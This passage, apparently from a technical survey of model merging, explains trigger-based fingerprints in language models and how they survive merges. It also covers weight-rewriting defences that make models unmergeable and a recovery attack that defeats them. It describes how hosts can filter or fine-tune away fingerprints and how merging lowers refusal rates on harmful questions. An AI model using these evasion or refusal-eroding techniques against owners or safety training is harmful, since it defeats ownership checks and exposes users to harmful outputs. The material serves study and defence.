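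For each sentence, the researchers rank the possible next words by probability. They set aside the most likely words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and choose at random from the next three, so that the continuation is sensible but unusual. For example, when a sentence about how people often overlook documentation stops at "until the", the marked model continues with "final stages". Such answers are close to what the model might have written anyway, so training it to give them does little damage. The researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

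They also took a version with 1,024 fingerprints and averaged it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version:

| Merge weight of the marked model | Fingerprints that survived |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% |

SLERP gave almost the same figures.

An owner with this many fingerprints doesn't need them all to survive. Suppose the owner asks M questions, drew each secret answer from k candidates, and claims a match only if more than m answers are right. As long as m is larger than M/k, the chance of wrongly accusing an unrelated model is limited:

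probability of a false match ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With M = 1,024, k = 3 and a threshold of m = 512, the chance that an unmarked model passes by luck is below 10⁻²⁴. The equal merge easily passes, with about 626 right answers. At a merge weight of 0.2, only about 109 answers are right, fewer than the 341 the formula allows for by luck. The formula is cautious, because most of the unmarked models the researchers checked gave most of the secret answers a probability under 10%. An owner could therefore justify a lower threshold, but only by testing many unmarked models.

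In *DNF* (dual-layer nested fingerprinting), Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to give a secret answer only when a request has both a certain style and a certain cue. One version uses program code that contains a variable with a special name, and another uses Shakespearean prose that contains particular words. Training examples with only the style or only the cue have normal answers, so that neither triggers the secret answer alone. Since the trigger is a rule rather than a fixed list of questions, the owner can write new questions if old ones leak. Only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts set off the fingerprint.

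The researchers merged three marked models, each with a different partner. With task arithmetic and equal merge weights, the Shakespearean fingerprint worked on 97% of attempts for Mistral-7B, 87% for Llama-3-8B and 95% for Falcon3-7B. At a merge weight of 0.3, the rates fell to 0%, 0% and 18%. TIES preserved the fingerprint much better, with rates of 59%, 78% and 100% at the same weight.

### Why studies disagree about ordinary fingerprints

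Cong and colleagues concluded that Instructional Fingerprint withstands merging, but Yamabe and colleagues found that it nearly disappears when the marked model's merge weight is 0.5 or less. Both teams used Llama-2-7B-Chat and WizardMath-7B. The table shows how often the secret answer appeared in merges made without DARE.

| Study and marked model | Method | Weight 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
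| Cong and colleagues, chat model | Task arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| | TIES | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yamabe and colleagues, chat model | Task arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 15% | 96% |
| | TIES | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Yamabe and colleagues, WizardMath | Task arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 8% | 97% |
| | TIES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. With task arithmetic, the fingerprint is always absent at 0.3 and nearly always present at 0.7. With TIES, the result depends on which model carries the fingerprint. TIES favours the donor with the larger changes, and the chat model may have larger changes than WizardMath. The favourable conclusion is based largely on TIES merges of a fingerprinted chat model, and the unfavourable one mainly on merges of a fingerprinted WizardMath.

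The two studies still differ on how often the chat model's fingerprint appeared after merging at equal weights with task arithmetic: 75% of the time in one study and 15% in Yamabe and colleagues' study. The first study got the fingerprint from six of eight prompts and counted any reply that contained the secret answer. Yamabe and colleagues sampled replies repeatedly and counted only those that began with it. The two teams may also have trained the fingerprint differently.

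The rarity of the trigger also matters. Xu and colleagues compared Instructional Fingerprint with HashChain, a method that uses everyday questions as triggers. HashChain's fingerprints had largely vanished at a merge weight of 0.5 with task arithmetic and 0.6 with TIES, while Instructional Fingerprint's survived much better. They suggest that merging disturbs rare words less because those words have less to do with a model's general behaviour.

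But rare words are easier to detect. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a host can refuse any prompt that scores too high. On one perplexity measure, the fingerprint questions scored 410 for Instructional Fingerprint, 104 for the Shakespearean version of DNF, 38 for HashChain and 13 for the code version of DNF. The code version survived merging slightly less well than Instructional Fingerprint, so an owner has to choose between a fingerprint more likely to survive a merge and one more likely to get past a filter.

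### Comparing a merge with an unmarked model

Many models on the Hub have no fingerprint, and their developers can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded. They can still compare a suspect model with their own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, do this with the models' internal representations, which requires the weights of both:

1. Feed the same 200 or so texts into both models. At one layer, record the activations, the numbers that the layer's units produce.
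2. Arrange each model's activations in a table X, with a row for each text and a column for each unit. Then calculate K = XXᵀ, which shows how similarly the model treats each pair of texts.
3. Compare the two versions of K with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC measures how closely the two versions of K vary together, after subtracting their averages. A score of 1 means both models group the texts in the same way.

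Someone could try to disguise a copied model by reordering its units, which doesn't change what it computes. In tests, this reduced the similarity score from a direct comparison of weights to 0. REEF still gave a score of 1, because reordering the columns of X leaves XXᵀ unchanged.

Models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.96 against it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.24. EvoLLM-JP-7B, a published merge of three models, scored 0.96 against Shisa-gamma-7B, 0.95 against WizardMath-7B-1.1 and 0.94 against Abel-7B.

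These scores may show only that the models share a base. All three donors descend from Mistral-7B, and fine-tuning barely changes what REEF measures. The older WizardMath-7B, for instance, scored 0.998 against its base, Llama-2-7B. Two models fine-tuned separately from one base would probably also score highly against each other, even though neither contains the other. To show that a merge contains their model, a developer would need it to score clearly higher than similar fine-tuned models that are not in the merge. A trained-in fingerprint avoids this problem because other models from the same base don't have it.

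Other comparisons need only queries to the suspect model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, collect the suspect's answers and calculate the probability the original model assigns to each successive word. They repeat the calculation with a few unrelated reference models, and a small neural network then scores whether the suspect is closer to the original than to the others. Across six original models and their derivatives, the method was right 82% to 96% of the time, compared with 78% to 92% for REEF. Merging made the original harder to distinguish from the reference models than fine-tuning did, because a merge also picks up output patterns from its other donors. The reference models come from other families, so this test could also mistake a sibling of the original for a derivative.

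*TRAP*, an older query-only method, searches for an odd string of text that makes an unaltered model produce a chosen number. Yamabe and colleagues found that it failed in every merge where a marked WizardMath had a weight of 0.5 or less. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a newer test that identified merges perfectly at every weight tried. But those merges all combined Qwen3-1.7B with its base model, so the result may not hold for less closely related models.

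### Merges that keep the donors apart

A mixture-of-experts merge keeps part of each donor's task vector separate as an "expert" instead of blending all the weights, and a small network called a router sets how much each expert contributes. *RouteMark* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the router's scores as a fingerprint. The method runs sample images from each expert's original task through the merged model and records the score that the router gives every expert at every layer. An expert trained on street numbers, for example, gets its highest scores on pictures of street numbers. The method then compares these patterns with those in a suspect model.

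One test used a merge with five experts, altered by fine-tuning, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and adding, removing or replacing experts. The reused experts still matched their originals, with average similarities of 0.91 to 0.95. For most of them, the best match scored more than 0.6 higher than the next best. For newly added experts, the gap was about 0.1 or less, so the method did not mistake them for copies.

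The experiments used only CLIP, a family of image-recognition models. The test requires the router's internal scores, which a chat service doesn't reveal. It also compares a suspect model with an earlier mixture-of-experts merge rather than with a donor alone, so it suits a developer who published such a merge better than one who published a donor.

### Removing a fingerprint or avoiding the test

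*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) lists two tactics for a host who suspects that a model has a fingerprint. The host can alter the model further by fine-tuning, compressing or pruning it, or can filter out suspicious questions.

Some marks survive fine-tuning better than others, and results differ between studies. When Yamabe and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on 52,000 instructions, MergePrint still worked every time, while Instructional Fingerprint's success rate fell to 34%. Xu and colleagues used smaller datasets and a lighter form of fine-tuning. In their tests, Instructional Fingerprint stayed at 100%, HashChain fell to 0%, and the Shakespearean version of DNF fell to between 76% and 89%. Yamabe and colleagues also tried pruning, and MergePrint survived when they deleted the smallest 50% of the weights but not the smallest 60%. When they deleted weights at random, a smaller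 share was enough to remove it. These tests altered the marked model itself, so they don't show what happens when someone first merges a model and then fine-tunes the result.

A host can more easily interfere with the questions used to check for a fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues found that adding an instruction to every prompt, as many chat services already do, cut detection from 99% to 55%. Training the fingerprints with a variety of such instructions brought it back to 98.5%. MergePrint depends on the exact wording of its question, and changing 5% of the characters at random reduced its success to 46%. This dependence makes the question hard to guess, but a host who strips unusual characters from prompts might disable the fingerprint without finding it.

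A host can also avoid copying the weights by training a new model on the marked model's answers, which is called distillation. Ordinary questions never trigger MergePrint's secret answer, so Yamabe and colleagues do not expect the fingerprint to carry over to the new model. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes a fingerprint in the way a model organises its answers on a chosen subject. A distilled model still had this fingerprint when only 5% of its training answers were on that subject.

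### False claims and what a match proves

A dishonest person could try to claim someone else's model by asking it odd questions, recording the answers and later presenting them as their own fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues prevent this with an idea from an earlier method, Chain & Hash. The owner calculates each secret answer from the question and a secret key using a cryptographic hash, a function whose output nobody can control. The owner can later reveal the key so that others can repeat the calculation. To fake a claim, someone would have to find a key that produces the model's existing answers, which is not feasible if there are enough questions.

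A hash does not stop someone from downloading a model, training their own fingerprint into it and publishing it as original work. Yamabe and colleagues put 20 fingerprints into one model and found that the first still worked, so the added fingerprint would not erase the real owner's. But both people could then pass a fingerprint test on the copy. A dated record of the fingerprints, or the owner's earlier release without the second fingerprint, would help show who came first.

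A trained-in fingerprint is strong evidence that a suspect model descends from the marked model, provided the owner kept the questions secret and also tested unrelated models. A match does not show who did the merging, because the person accused may have used an existing merge whose publisher never credited the marked model. Nor does it establish a breach of the licence, since most licences allow merging as long as the publisher keeps to their conditions. Yang and colleagues advise treating their test as supporting evidence rather than definitive proof.

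The lack of a match is even weaker evidence, because most of these fingerprints, apart from MergePrint, become unreliable when the marked model's merge weight is below about 0.5. MergePrint's published tests go no lower than 0.1, and repeated merging can reduce the marked model's share well below that.

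## Altering a model so that it cannot be merged

A fingerprint can help a developer only after someone has merged their model. Several research groups have tried to stop the merge from working at all. The developer alters the model before publishing it, so that it works normally alone but ruins any merge that includes it. Donor B's developer in the licensing example, who forbade the publication of altered versions, might want this protection.

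### Different weights, same outputs

These methods rely on the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function. A developer can reorder a network's hidden units, or can use the multiplication in the attention layers of a Transformer, the design of most current language models. An attention layer calculates a "query" and a "key" for each word, and the product of one word's query and another word's key sets how strongly the second word influences the first.

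Suppose a tiny model has one query weight, 2, and one key weight, 3. Only their product, 6, affects the output. The developer can multiply the query weight by 10 and divide the key weight by 10 without changing the output.

| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Altered model | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Someone else's unaltered donor | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the original model and the donor | 2 | 3 | 6 |
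| Average of the altered model and the donor | 11 | 1.65 | 18.15 |

Averaging the altered model with an ordinary donor triples the product. A real model has many such pairs in every layer, and errors this large in all of them make the merged model useless.

The alteration moves the model's weights out of the loss basin they shared with other donor models from the same base and into a different basin, where the model performs just as well. The straight line between its weights and those of the other donors now crosses a region of high error, and the merged model falls in that region.

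### Rewriting the weights of a finished model

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, presented the first defence of this kind, PaRaMS. It changes both main parts of a Transformer:

- **Feed-forward layers.** These layers pass each word's data through a set of hidden units, and PaRaMS reorders the units. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and offsets leading into the units, and W₂ the weights leading out, the published versions are PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ. P is a permutation matrix, a grid of 0s and 1s that rearranges a list. An algorithm chooses the order that puts the weights as far as possible from those of the base model.
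- **Attention layers.** PaRaMS multiplies the query weights by random numbers and divides the key weights by the same numbers, as in the example above. It treats a second pair, the value and output weights, in the same way.

Wei and colleagues tested PaRaMS mainly on image-recognition Transformers. In one experiment with ViT-B/32, the protected donor read photographed house numbers and the other donors covered six other tasks. The merged model's accuracy was 84.1% without protection and 7.1% with it. The damage also extends to the other donors' tasks. When the researchers merged a protected car-recognition model with an unprotected one for satellite images, accuracy on the satellite images was 12.8%, compared with 99.8% when neither model was protected.

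The method also worked on a language model. A Llama 2 model that classified the emotion in a text was right 99.8% of the time before merging, with or without protection. After it was merged with an instruction-following model, accuracy was 97.6% without protection and 21.4% with it.

Wang and colleagues considered PaRaMS too easy to reverse and designed MergeLock, which changes only the attention layers but changes them more thoroughly. Each attention layer has several "heads", which calculate their own queries and keys. For every head, MergeLock generates a random invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. If Q and K hold the queries and keys for a text, with one row per word, then

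(QA)(A⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ

and the layer's output stays the same. PaRaMS only rescales each number in a query, whereas A can also blend the numbers together. Feed-forward layers don't allow blending, because they apply a non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, between the first set of weights and the second. Reordering the units is harmless there, but mixing them would change the result.

Wang and colleagues measured how far this moves a model's weights from the base model's, using the square root of the summed squared differences. For the query and key weights of one image model, the average distance was 0.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 after PaRaMS and 270.3 after MergeLock. Merges that included this model averaged 78.1% accuracy without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock.

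The researchers then tried to realign the protected models before merging. This brought the PaRaMS merges back to 77.8% but the MergeLock merges only to 5.4%. However, they searched only for rotations when they attacked MergeLock, and a rotation can't undo the stretching that MergeLock also applies. The test therefore doesn't show whether a more general search would succeed.

MergeLock lets the developer permit reuse by keeping the matrices as a secret key and giving them to authorised users, who can restore the original weights and merge them as usual. The key does not control what those users do next, and any of them could publish the restored model.

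Li and colleagues went back to protecting both parts of the Transformer with their method, MergeBarrier. In the attention layers, it applies the same orthogonal matrix (which rotates or reflects without stretching) to queries and keys. The matrix reverses only the directions that matter most to the attention scores. Reversing every direction would do the most damage to a merge, but anyone could then recover the original weights by flipping the signs.

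In the feed-forward layers, MergeBarrier replaces the non-linear function with a close polynomial approximation, and the developer publishes the polynomial's coefficients instead of the original weights. Anyone trying to merge the model then lacks numbers that correspond to those of other donors. Li and colleagues argue that recovering the original weights would amount to solving "learning with errors", a problem whose assumed difficulty is the basis of many cryptographic systems. The new layers need more calculation than the old ones, but much of it can run in parallel.

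Li and colleagues tested MergeBarrier on three specialist models derived from LLaMA-2-13B. When neither the instruction-following model nor the mathematics model was protected, a merge of the two solved 62.2% of a set of grade-school problems. When the mathematics model was protected, the merge solved none. The protected mathematics model solved 57.9% on its own, down from 58.8% without protection.

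Most of MergeBarrier's benefit came from protecting the attention layers. Averaged over all the merges in the study, unprotected models scored 8.3 times as high as models with full MergeBarrier protection. Models with only the attention layers protected scored 3.8 times as high as fully protected ones, and models with only the feed-forward layers protected scored 7.2 times as high. Li and colleagues also merged models protected by PaRaMS after using the base model to undo its changes. These scored 8.2 times as high, so PaRaMS gave almost no protection against someone who took that step.

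### Changing the fine-tuning instead

The methods above rewrite a finished model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, start earlier. Their method, MergeGuard, has two stages:

1. During fine-tuning, add a penalty on large weights. This spreads what the model learns over many small changes instead of a few large ones.
2. After fine-tuning, weaken some of the changes: θ_published = θ − βM⊙τ. Here θ is the fine-tuned model and τ its task vector. M is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies weight by weight.

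The researchers used β = 1 throughout. Since θ − τ is the base model, stage 2 resets the selected weights (about 9%) to their base values. It leaves the layers the model needs most unchanged. A model whose knowledge is widely spread can tolerate this loss when it runs alone, but in a merge, other donors' changes dilute and disturb what remains.

Unlike PaRaMS and MergeLock, MergeGuard changes the model's outputs. On ViT-L/14, a larger image model, it lowered accuracy by about four points on cars (92.4% to 88.3%) and satellite images (99.8% to 95.5%), and by less than two points on six other tasks. Average accuracy after merging fell from 84.5% to 40.3%. The protection was uneven. With plain averaging, the merged model still recognised 76.6% of cars, compared with 81.6% without protection.

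Chen, Tsai and colleagues also tried two attacks by someone who knows about the defence. One subtracted a fraction of the protected model's weights from the merge, which raised average accuracy to 64.6%. The other used some training data to estimate the direction of the protective change and avoided that direction while retraining, which gave 51.8%. The base model scored 65.1% on the same tasks without fine-tuning, so someone using the first attack would have gained nothing, on average, from including the protected donor.

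A different idea underlies TRAP², which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*. (It has no connection with the fingerprint test called TRAP.) Most merges shrink each donor's task vector. A plain average of eight donors, for instance, includes an eighth of each. TRAP² trains the model to work when its task vector has full strength and to fail at other strengths. The training minimises

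L(θ₀ + τ) − c × average of L(θ₀ + sτ)/s

where L is the model's error, s is a strength drawn at random from a range that leaves out values close to 1, and c sets how much the failures count. The first term rewards good performance for the published model. The minus sign makes the training increase the error at every other strength. Dividing by s gives extra weight to small values, where the training signal would otherwise be faint.

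TRAP² doesn't depend on how attention works, so it also suits models that are not Transformers. Developers can also use it for adapters, which users add to their own copies of the base model. MergeLock can't protect adapters, because its hidden matrix has to act on the base weights and the adapter's changes together. The user's copy of the base is unaltered, so the protected adapter no longer fits it. When Jang and colleagues applied a modified MergeLock to adapters for ViT-B/32, the protected models had an average accuracy of about 6% or less before any merging, compared with 88.1% for both ordinary adapters and those trained with TRAP². Their modified PaRaMS left the models usable but didn't impede merging.

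The researchers then merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones. The table gives the average accuracy on the protected adapter's task.

| Base model and merging method | Base model alone | Merge without protection | Merge with TRAP² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 42.5% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| ViT-B/32, TIES | 42.5% | 48.0% | 36.5% |
| ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 60.6% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
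| ViT-L/14, TSV (a newer method) | 60.6% | 72.4% | 42.0% |

In every row, the merge with the protected adapter did worse than the base model. However, three of the four unprotected merges were only slightly better than the base, so merging gained little even without the protection. The TSV result is the most informative because the unprotected TSV merge had clearly gained from the donor.

Merges that included a model protected by TRAP² failed even when the researchers chose the best merge weight for each merge from a range that included 1, which adds the protected task vector at full strength. The other donors' changes probably move the model away from the narrow region where the protected one works. Suitable data helped somewhat. Fine-tuning the finished merge on examples of the tasks gave 45.5% on ViT-B/32, compared with 56.9% for an unprotected merge. A more elaborate method, which learns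 the merge weights by imitating the original models, gave 49.2% compared with 73.8%.

TRAP² makes each training step take 1.72 times as long, and the developer has to tune c separately for each dataset. Jang and colleagues tested TRAP² mostly on image models. They also tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of mathematics problems, where merging a protected adapter with an ordinary one caused the same collapse.

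### How the base model reveals the hidden change

In June 2026, Guo, Zheng and colleagues, in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026), showed that PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier share a weakness. Fine-tuning barely moves a model. By overall size, a task vector is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base model's weights. If a developer hides a set of weights by multiplying it by a secret matrix P, the published weights are

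(θ₀ + τ)P = θ₀P + τP

and nearly all of this is θ₀P. Anyone can download θ₀. The person merging can therefore look for the matrix that turns the published weights back into something as close as possible to the base, and that matrix will be almost exactly the reverse of P.

A small example shows why this recovers the fine-tuned model rather than just the base. Suppose fine-tuning changed two query weights from 2.02 and 3.97 to 2 and 4, and the developer then hid them by multiplying both by 10. The published weights are 20 and 40. The single multiplier that brings them closest to the base, in the least-squares sense, is

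(20 × 2.02 + 40 × 3.97) / (20² + 40²) = 0.0996

which gives 1.992 and 3.984. These aren't exactly right, but the second weight is again twice the first, as it was after fine-tuning and not in the base model. One multiplier can't absorb the separate changes to two weights. In a real attention head, hundreds of weights share each row of the secret matrix, so most of what fine-tuning added survives the recovery.

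For attention layers, the full attack calculates the best matrix directly with a standard least-squares formula. For feed-forward layers, it compares every hidden unit with every unit in the base model and finds the best overall matching, which undoes the reordering. Neither step needs training or data. The person merging doesn't have to know which defence the developer used, if any, because running the procedure on an undefended donor does it almost no harm.

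*MirageNet* (2026), a paper on protecting models stored on users' devices, describes the same problem. When disguised weights closely resemble a public model's, an attacker can find them and recover the originals with simple linear transformations.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack by protecting one donor, merging it with ordinary donors by task arithmetic, and measuring performance on the protected donor's task. The ViT-B/32 figures are averages over eight image tasks. The figures for Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, are averages of its scores for following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing code.

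| Defence | ViT-B/32, merged | ViT-B/32, merged after recovery | Qwen2-7B, merged | Qwen2-7B, merged after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | | 49.1% | |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% | 3.1% | 48.9% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% | 2.3% | 49.0% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% | 15.8% | 47.1% |

On the mathematics problems alone, the Qwen2-7B merge solved 66.8% without protection, 2.1% with MergeLock and 66.5% after recovery. Guo and colleagues' recovery worked because it allowed any matrix, while the test that MergeLock's designers ran had allowed only rotations.

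Guo and colleagues bypassed MergeBarrier without solving the hard mathematical problem. They replaced the rewritten feed-forward layers with the base model's and recovered only the attention layers, which preserved most of the donor's skill. Using all three defences on one model also added little protection, as recovery still raised accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 4.2% to 60.7%.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated an attack of this kind on PaRaMS. In their own experiment, using the base model to reverse the changes raised merged accuracy from 7.1% to 80.3%. They responded by setting a random 10% of the protected model's weights to zero, which makes the original arrangement harder to find. The attack then raised merged accuracy to only 64.4%, though zeroing the weights also lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about one point. Guo and colleagues' attack largely overcame this defence too,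 restoring the accuracy of ViT-B/32 merges to 65.0%, about two points below that of merges using an unprotected model.

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for the attack, but it is weak for attention layers. There, the recovered weights differ from the real fine-tuned weights by no more than the size of the task vector, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. The base model's own weights also meet that standard. The convincing evidence for the attack is the accuracy of the merges. The guarantee is much stronger for reordered feed-forward layers, because recovery is exact as long as the task vector is small compared with the differences between the base model's hidden units.

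### Moving further from the base

If recovery works because fine-tuned models stay so close to their base, a developer could deliberately move further away. Guo and colleagues propose this in a defence called ARF (anchor-repulsive fine-tuning). During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for each set of attention weights that is still too near the base:

penalty = max(0, 0.05 × ‖θ₀‖ − ‖θ − θ₀‖)

The penalty disappears once the distance reaches 5% of the size of the base weights. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but that would push the weights away only after they had passed the limit, which contradicts the paper's description.) The developer then hides the attention weights with secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. A larger task vector makes it harder to infer those matrices from the base model.

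| Defence | ViT-B/32, merged | ViT-B/32, merged after recovery | ViT-L/14, merged | ViT-L/14, merged after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | | 84.6% | |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% | 4.3% | 82.7% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| ARF | 4.6% | 27.4% | 4.5% | 29.3% |

ARF only slightly reduced the accuracy of models that were not merged. Protected ViT-B/32 models averaged 88.1%, compared with 88.8% for normally fine-tuned models and 86.3% for models protected with MergeGuard.

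In Chen, Tsai and colleagues' experiments, the ViT-L/14 base model scored 65.1% on these tasks. Even after recovery, a merge with an ARF-protected donor was far worse than the base model, so there would be no reason to use it. The MergeGuard merges recovered to about the base model's level on average, but MergeGuard protected some donors and not others. The merge recovered to 90.5% on satellite images, well above the base model's 62.7%, but to only 48.7% on handwritten digits, well below the base model's 76.4%.

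The same experiments cast doubt on an earlier comparison. Chen, Tsai and colleagues had reported that merged accuracy on ViT-L/14 was about 63% with PaRaMS, much higher than with MergeGuard. Guo and colleagues used the same model, tasks and merging method and measured 6% for PaRaMS. Chen, Tsai and colleagues may have applied PaRaMS less completely. PaRaMS seems to damage a merge more than MergeGuard does, at least before recovery.

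ARF has so far been tested only against its own designers' attack, and MergeLock also looked secure at that stage. The 27.4% therefore applies to only one recovery method, and a better one might recover more. The recovery procedure does not apply directly to TRAP², which has no secret matrix to undo, and Guo and colleagues did not test it.

### What protection does not block

All these defences leave a working model in public by design, so it can still be reused in several ways. Someone can copy the whole model and publish it under another name. They can also keep it separate from a second model and send each question to whichever handles it better, though this requires storing both. Or they can fine-tune the protected model on a new task. Fine-tuning takes data and computing power that a merge does not need, but the protection has no effect on it because the model is not averaged with another.

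An attacker can use distillation to bypass the defence even if recovery fails. Wei and colleagues showed this with PaRaMS after adding the random deletions. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the protected model's answers to unlabelled examples, then merged that copy, whose weights the defence had not altered.

The resulting merge had an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 84.1% for a merge with the unprotected original. Wei and colleagues expect this method to work against any defence that keeps the published model useful. But they consider it impractical because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model, and someone with that much data and computing power could train their own. Chen, Tsai and colleagues also assume that a free rider would not commit those resources.

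The argument is good when labelled data is easy to get, as it is for handwritten digits, but weaker when labels are expensive. If a developer paid doctors to label medical images, a free rider with many unlabelled images could get labels for them from the published model for only the cost of running it. With this kind of protection, taking a skill requires a training run instead of minutes of computing. That will deter many people who merge models casually, but not a company that badly wants the skill.

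Timing also matters, because protecting a new release achieves little if an earlier, unprotected version is still in circulation.

### The cost to permitted reuse

An unmergeable model ruins merges even when its licence allows them. Most models on the Hub have permissive licences, and a developer who released a protected model under Apache 2.0 would be granting permission to merge it while making that permission almost useless. The protection can also harm other developers' work, because a merge with one protected donor can lose the skills of all the others. Someone who doesn't know about the protection may spend hours adjusting merge weights before working out which donor caused the problem.

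Tools made for the base model, such as adapters, may also stop working. An adapter changes weights at particular positions, and PaRaMS and MergeLock rearrange the model so that those positions no longer have the same function. An adapter trained on the original base would therefore not fit the protected model, though a user could train a new one.

Jang and colleagues recommend a clear label, such as a note in the model's README file saying that it is intended for use alone and may not merge reliably. This would save honest users from wasting effort on a merge. A free rider could also use the label to identify which donors to run through a recovery procedure, but the procedure hardly affects ordinary donors, so the free rider could run it on all of them anyway.

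A better arrangement would let the developer decide who may merge the model. Of these methods, only MergeLock offers this, through a key, and the developer has to deal with each user individually. Guo and colleagues also showed that people without the key can work out the matrices from the base model, which removes the protection. Wei and colleagues leave owner-controlled merging to future work, and Jang and colleagues put it outside the scope of their paper.

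### Sharing only some of the layers

Developers who want to merge with known partners can withhold part of each model instead of disguising it. In partial merging, every participant fine-tunes the same base model, sends the layers up to an agreed point to be merged, and keeps the later layers private. Each participant then runs the merged layers followed by their own private ones. This can't protect a model whose full weights are already on the Hub.

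Sharing more layers improves the merged model but exposes more of each participant's work. Wu, Hao and Lim found in *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* that merging 75% of the layers of ViT-B/32 kept at least 85.9% of the accuracy of a full merge.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether one participant could copy another's model. Their attack, ModelPirate, reproduces the behaviour of the private layers but does not recover their weights. The attacker sends the victim's model about 100 queries and records the outputs. They then add new layers after the victim's shared layers and train only the new ones until the combined model gives similar outputs.

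The outcome depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The table shows the copy's accuracy when the victim's model was a ViT-B/32 that classified textures. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the copy scored above 52.8%, the partly merged model's score on the same task.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| None of the three items below | 2.4% |
| The victim's shared layers | 37.3% |
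| The structure of the private layers | 2.7% |
| Some of the victim's training data | 18.9% |
| Shared layers and some training data | 68.4% |
| Shared layers and private structure | 85.2% |
| Private structure and some training data | 49.9% |
| All three | 62.9% |

For this model, all three successful attacks used the victim's shared layers. The pattern is less regular elsewhere. With ViT-L/14, knowing only the structure of the private layers was enough to make a copy that scored 65.4% on textures, although the partly merged model scored 72.5%. The last row of the table shows that extra knowledge didn't always help.

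Wu and colleagues recommend that a trusted party carry out the merge, so that participants do not see each other's shared layers before the layers are combined. They also consider it more important to protect those layers and the training data than to hide the structure of the private part. If a participant's model answers outside queries, an attacker could still use its outputs to copy it, but without the shared layers would usually need far more than 100 queries to make a good copy.

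## What ordinary merging does to safety training

The defences against merging protect a donor model's developer. But merging can also harm users, even when everyone involved means well, because the merged model may answer harmful requests that one of its donors would have refused.

### How a merge weakens refusal

Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse by changing its weights, just as it teaches mathematics. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, the base model Llama-2-7B refused 4% of harmful questions and its chat version refused 78%. The chat model's task vector contains the weight changes that cause this difference, and task arithmetic multiplies that vector by the chat model's merge weight.

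Halving the task vector doesn't simply halve the refusal rate, because a model either refuses a question or answers it. Suppose a score measures which way a model leans on one question, with positive numbers for refusing and negative ones for answering. The base model scores −2, and safety training adds 5, so the chat model scores +3 and refuses. If a merge scales the effect of safety training by the merge weight α, the merged model scores −2 + 5α and refuses whenever α is above 0.4. On a less obviously harmful question, safety training might add only 3, and the merged model would then refuse only when α is above 0.67. The refusal rate at a given merge weight is the share of questions whose tipping point lies below it. (Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough picture.)

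The other donor can push the merged model towards answering as well as dilute its refusal, because fine-tuning datasets for specialist models often contain an answer to every question. If the mathematics model's changes add −2 at full strength, the score for the first question becomes −2 + 5α − 2(1 − α), and the tipping point rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

If the donors were instead all fine-tuned from the same chat model, each donor inherits its refusals. Averaging should leave those refusals in place unless some donor's fine-tuning has damaged them.

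### A chat model merged with a mathematics model

Cong and colleagues merged unmarked copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and WizardMath-7B before testing any fingerprints. They asked each merged model 50 forbidden questions about subjects such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods. WizardMath alone refused 22% of them. The table shows how often the merged models refused.

| Merge weight of the chat model | Task arithmetic | Task arithmetic with DARE | TIES | TIES with DARE |
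|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 10% | 60% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 34% | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 44% | 72% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 76% | 74% | 84% |

With task arithmetic, the refusal rate fits the idea of tipping points. If it changed linearly with the merge weight, it would be 61% at a weight of 0.7 and 39% at 0.3. The measured rates were 76% and 30%, so as the weight fell, the refusal rate dropped little at first and then a lot.

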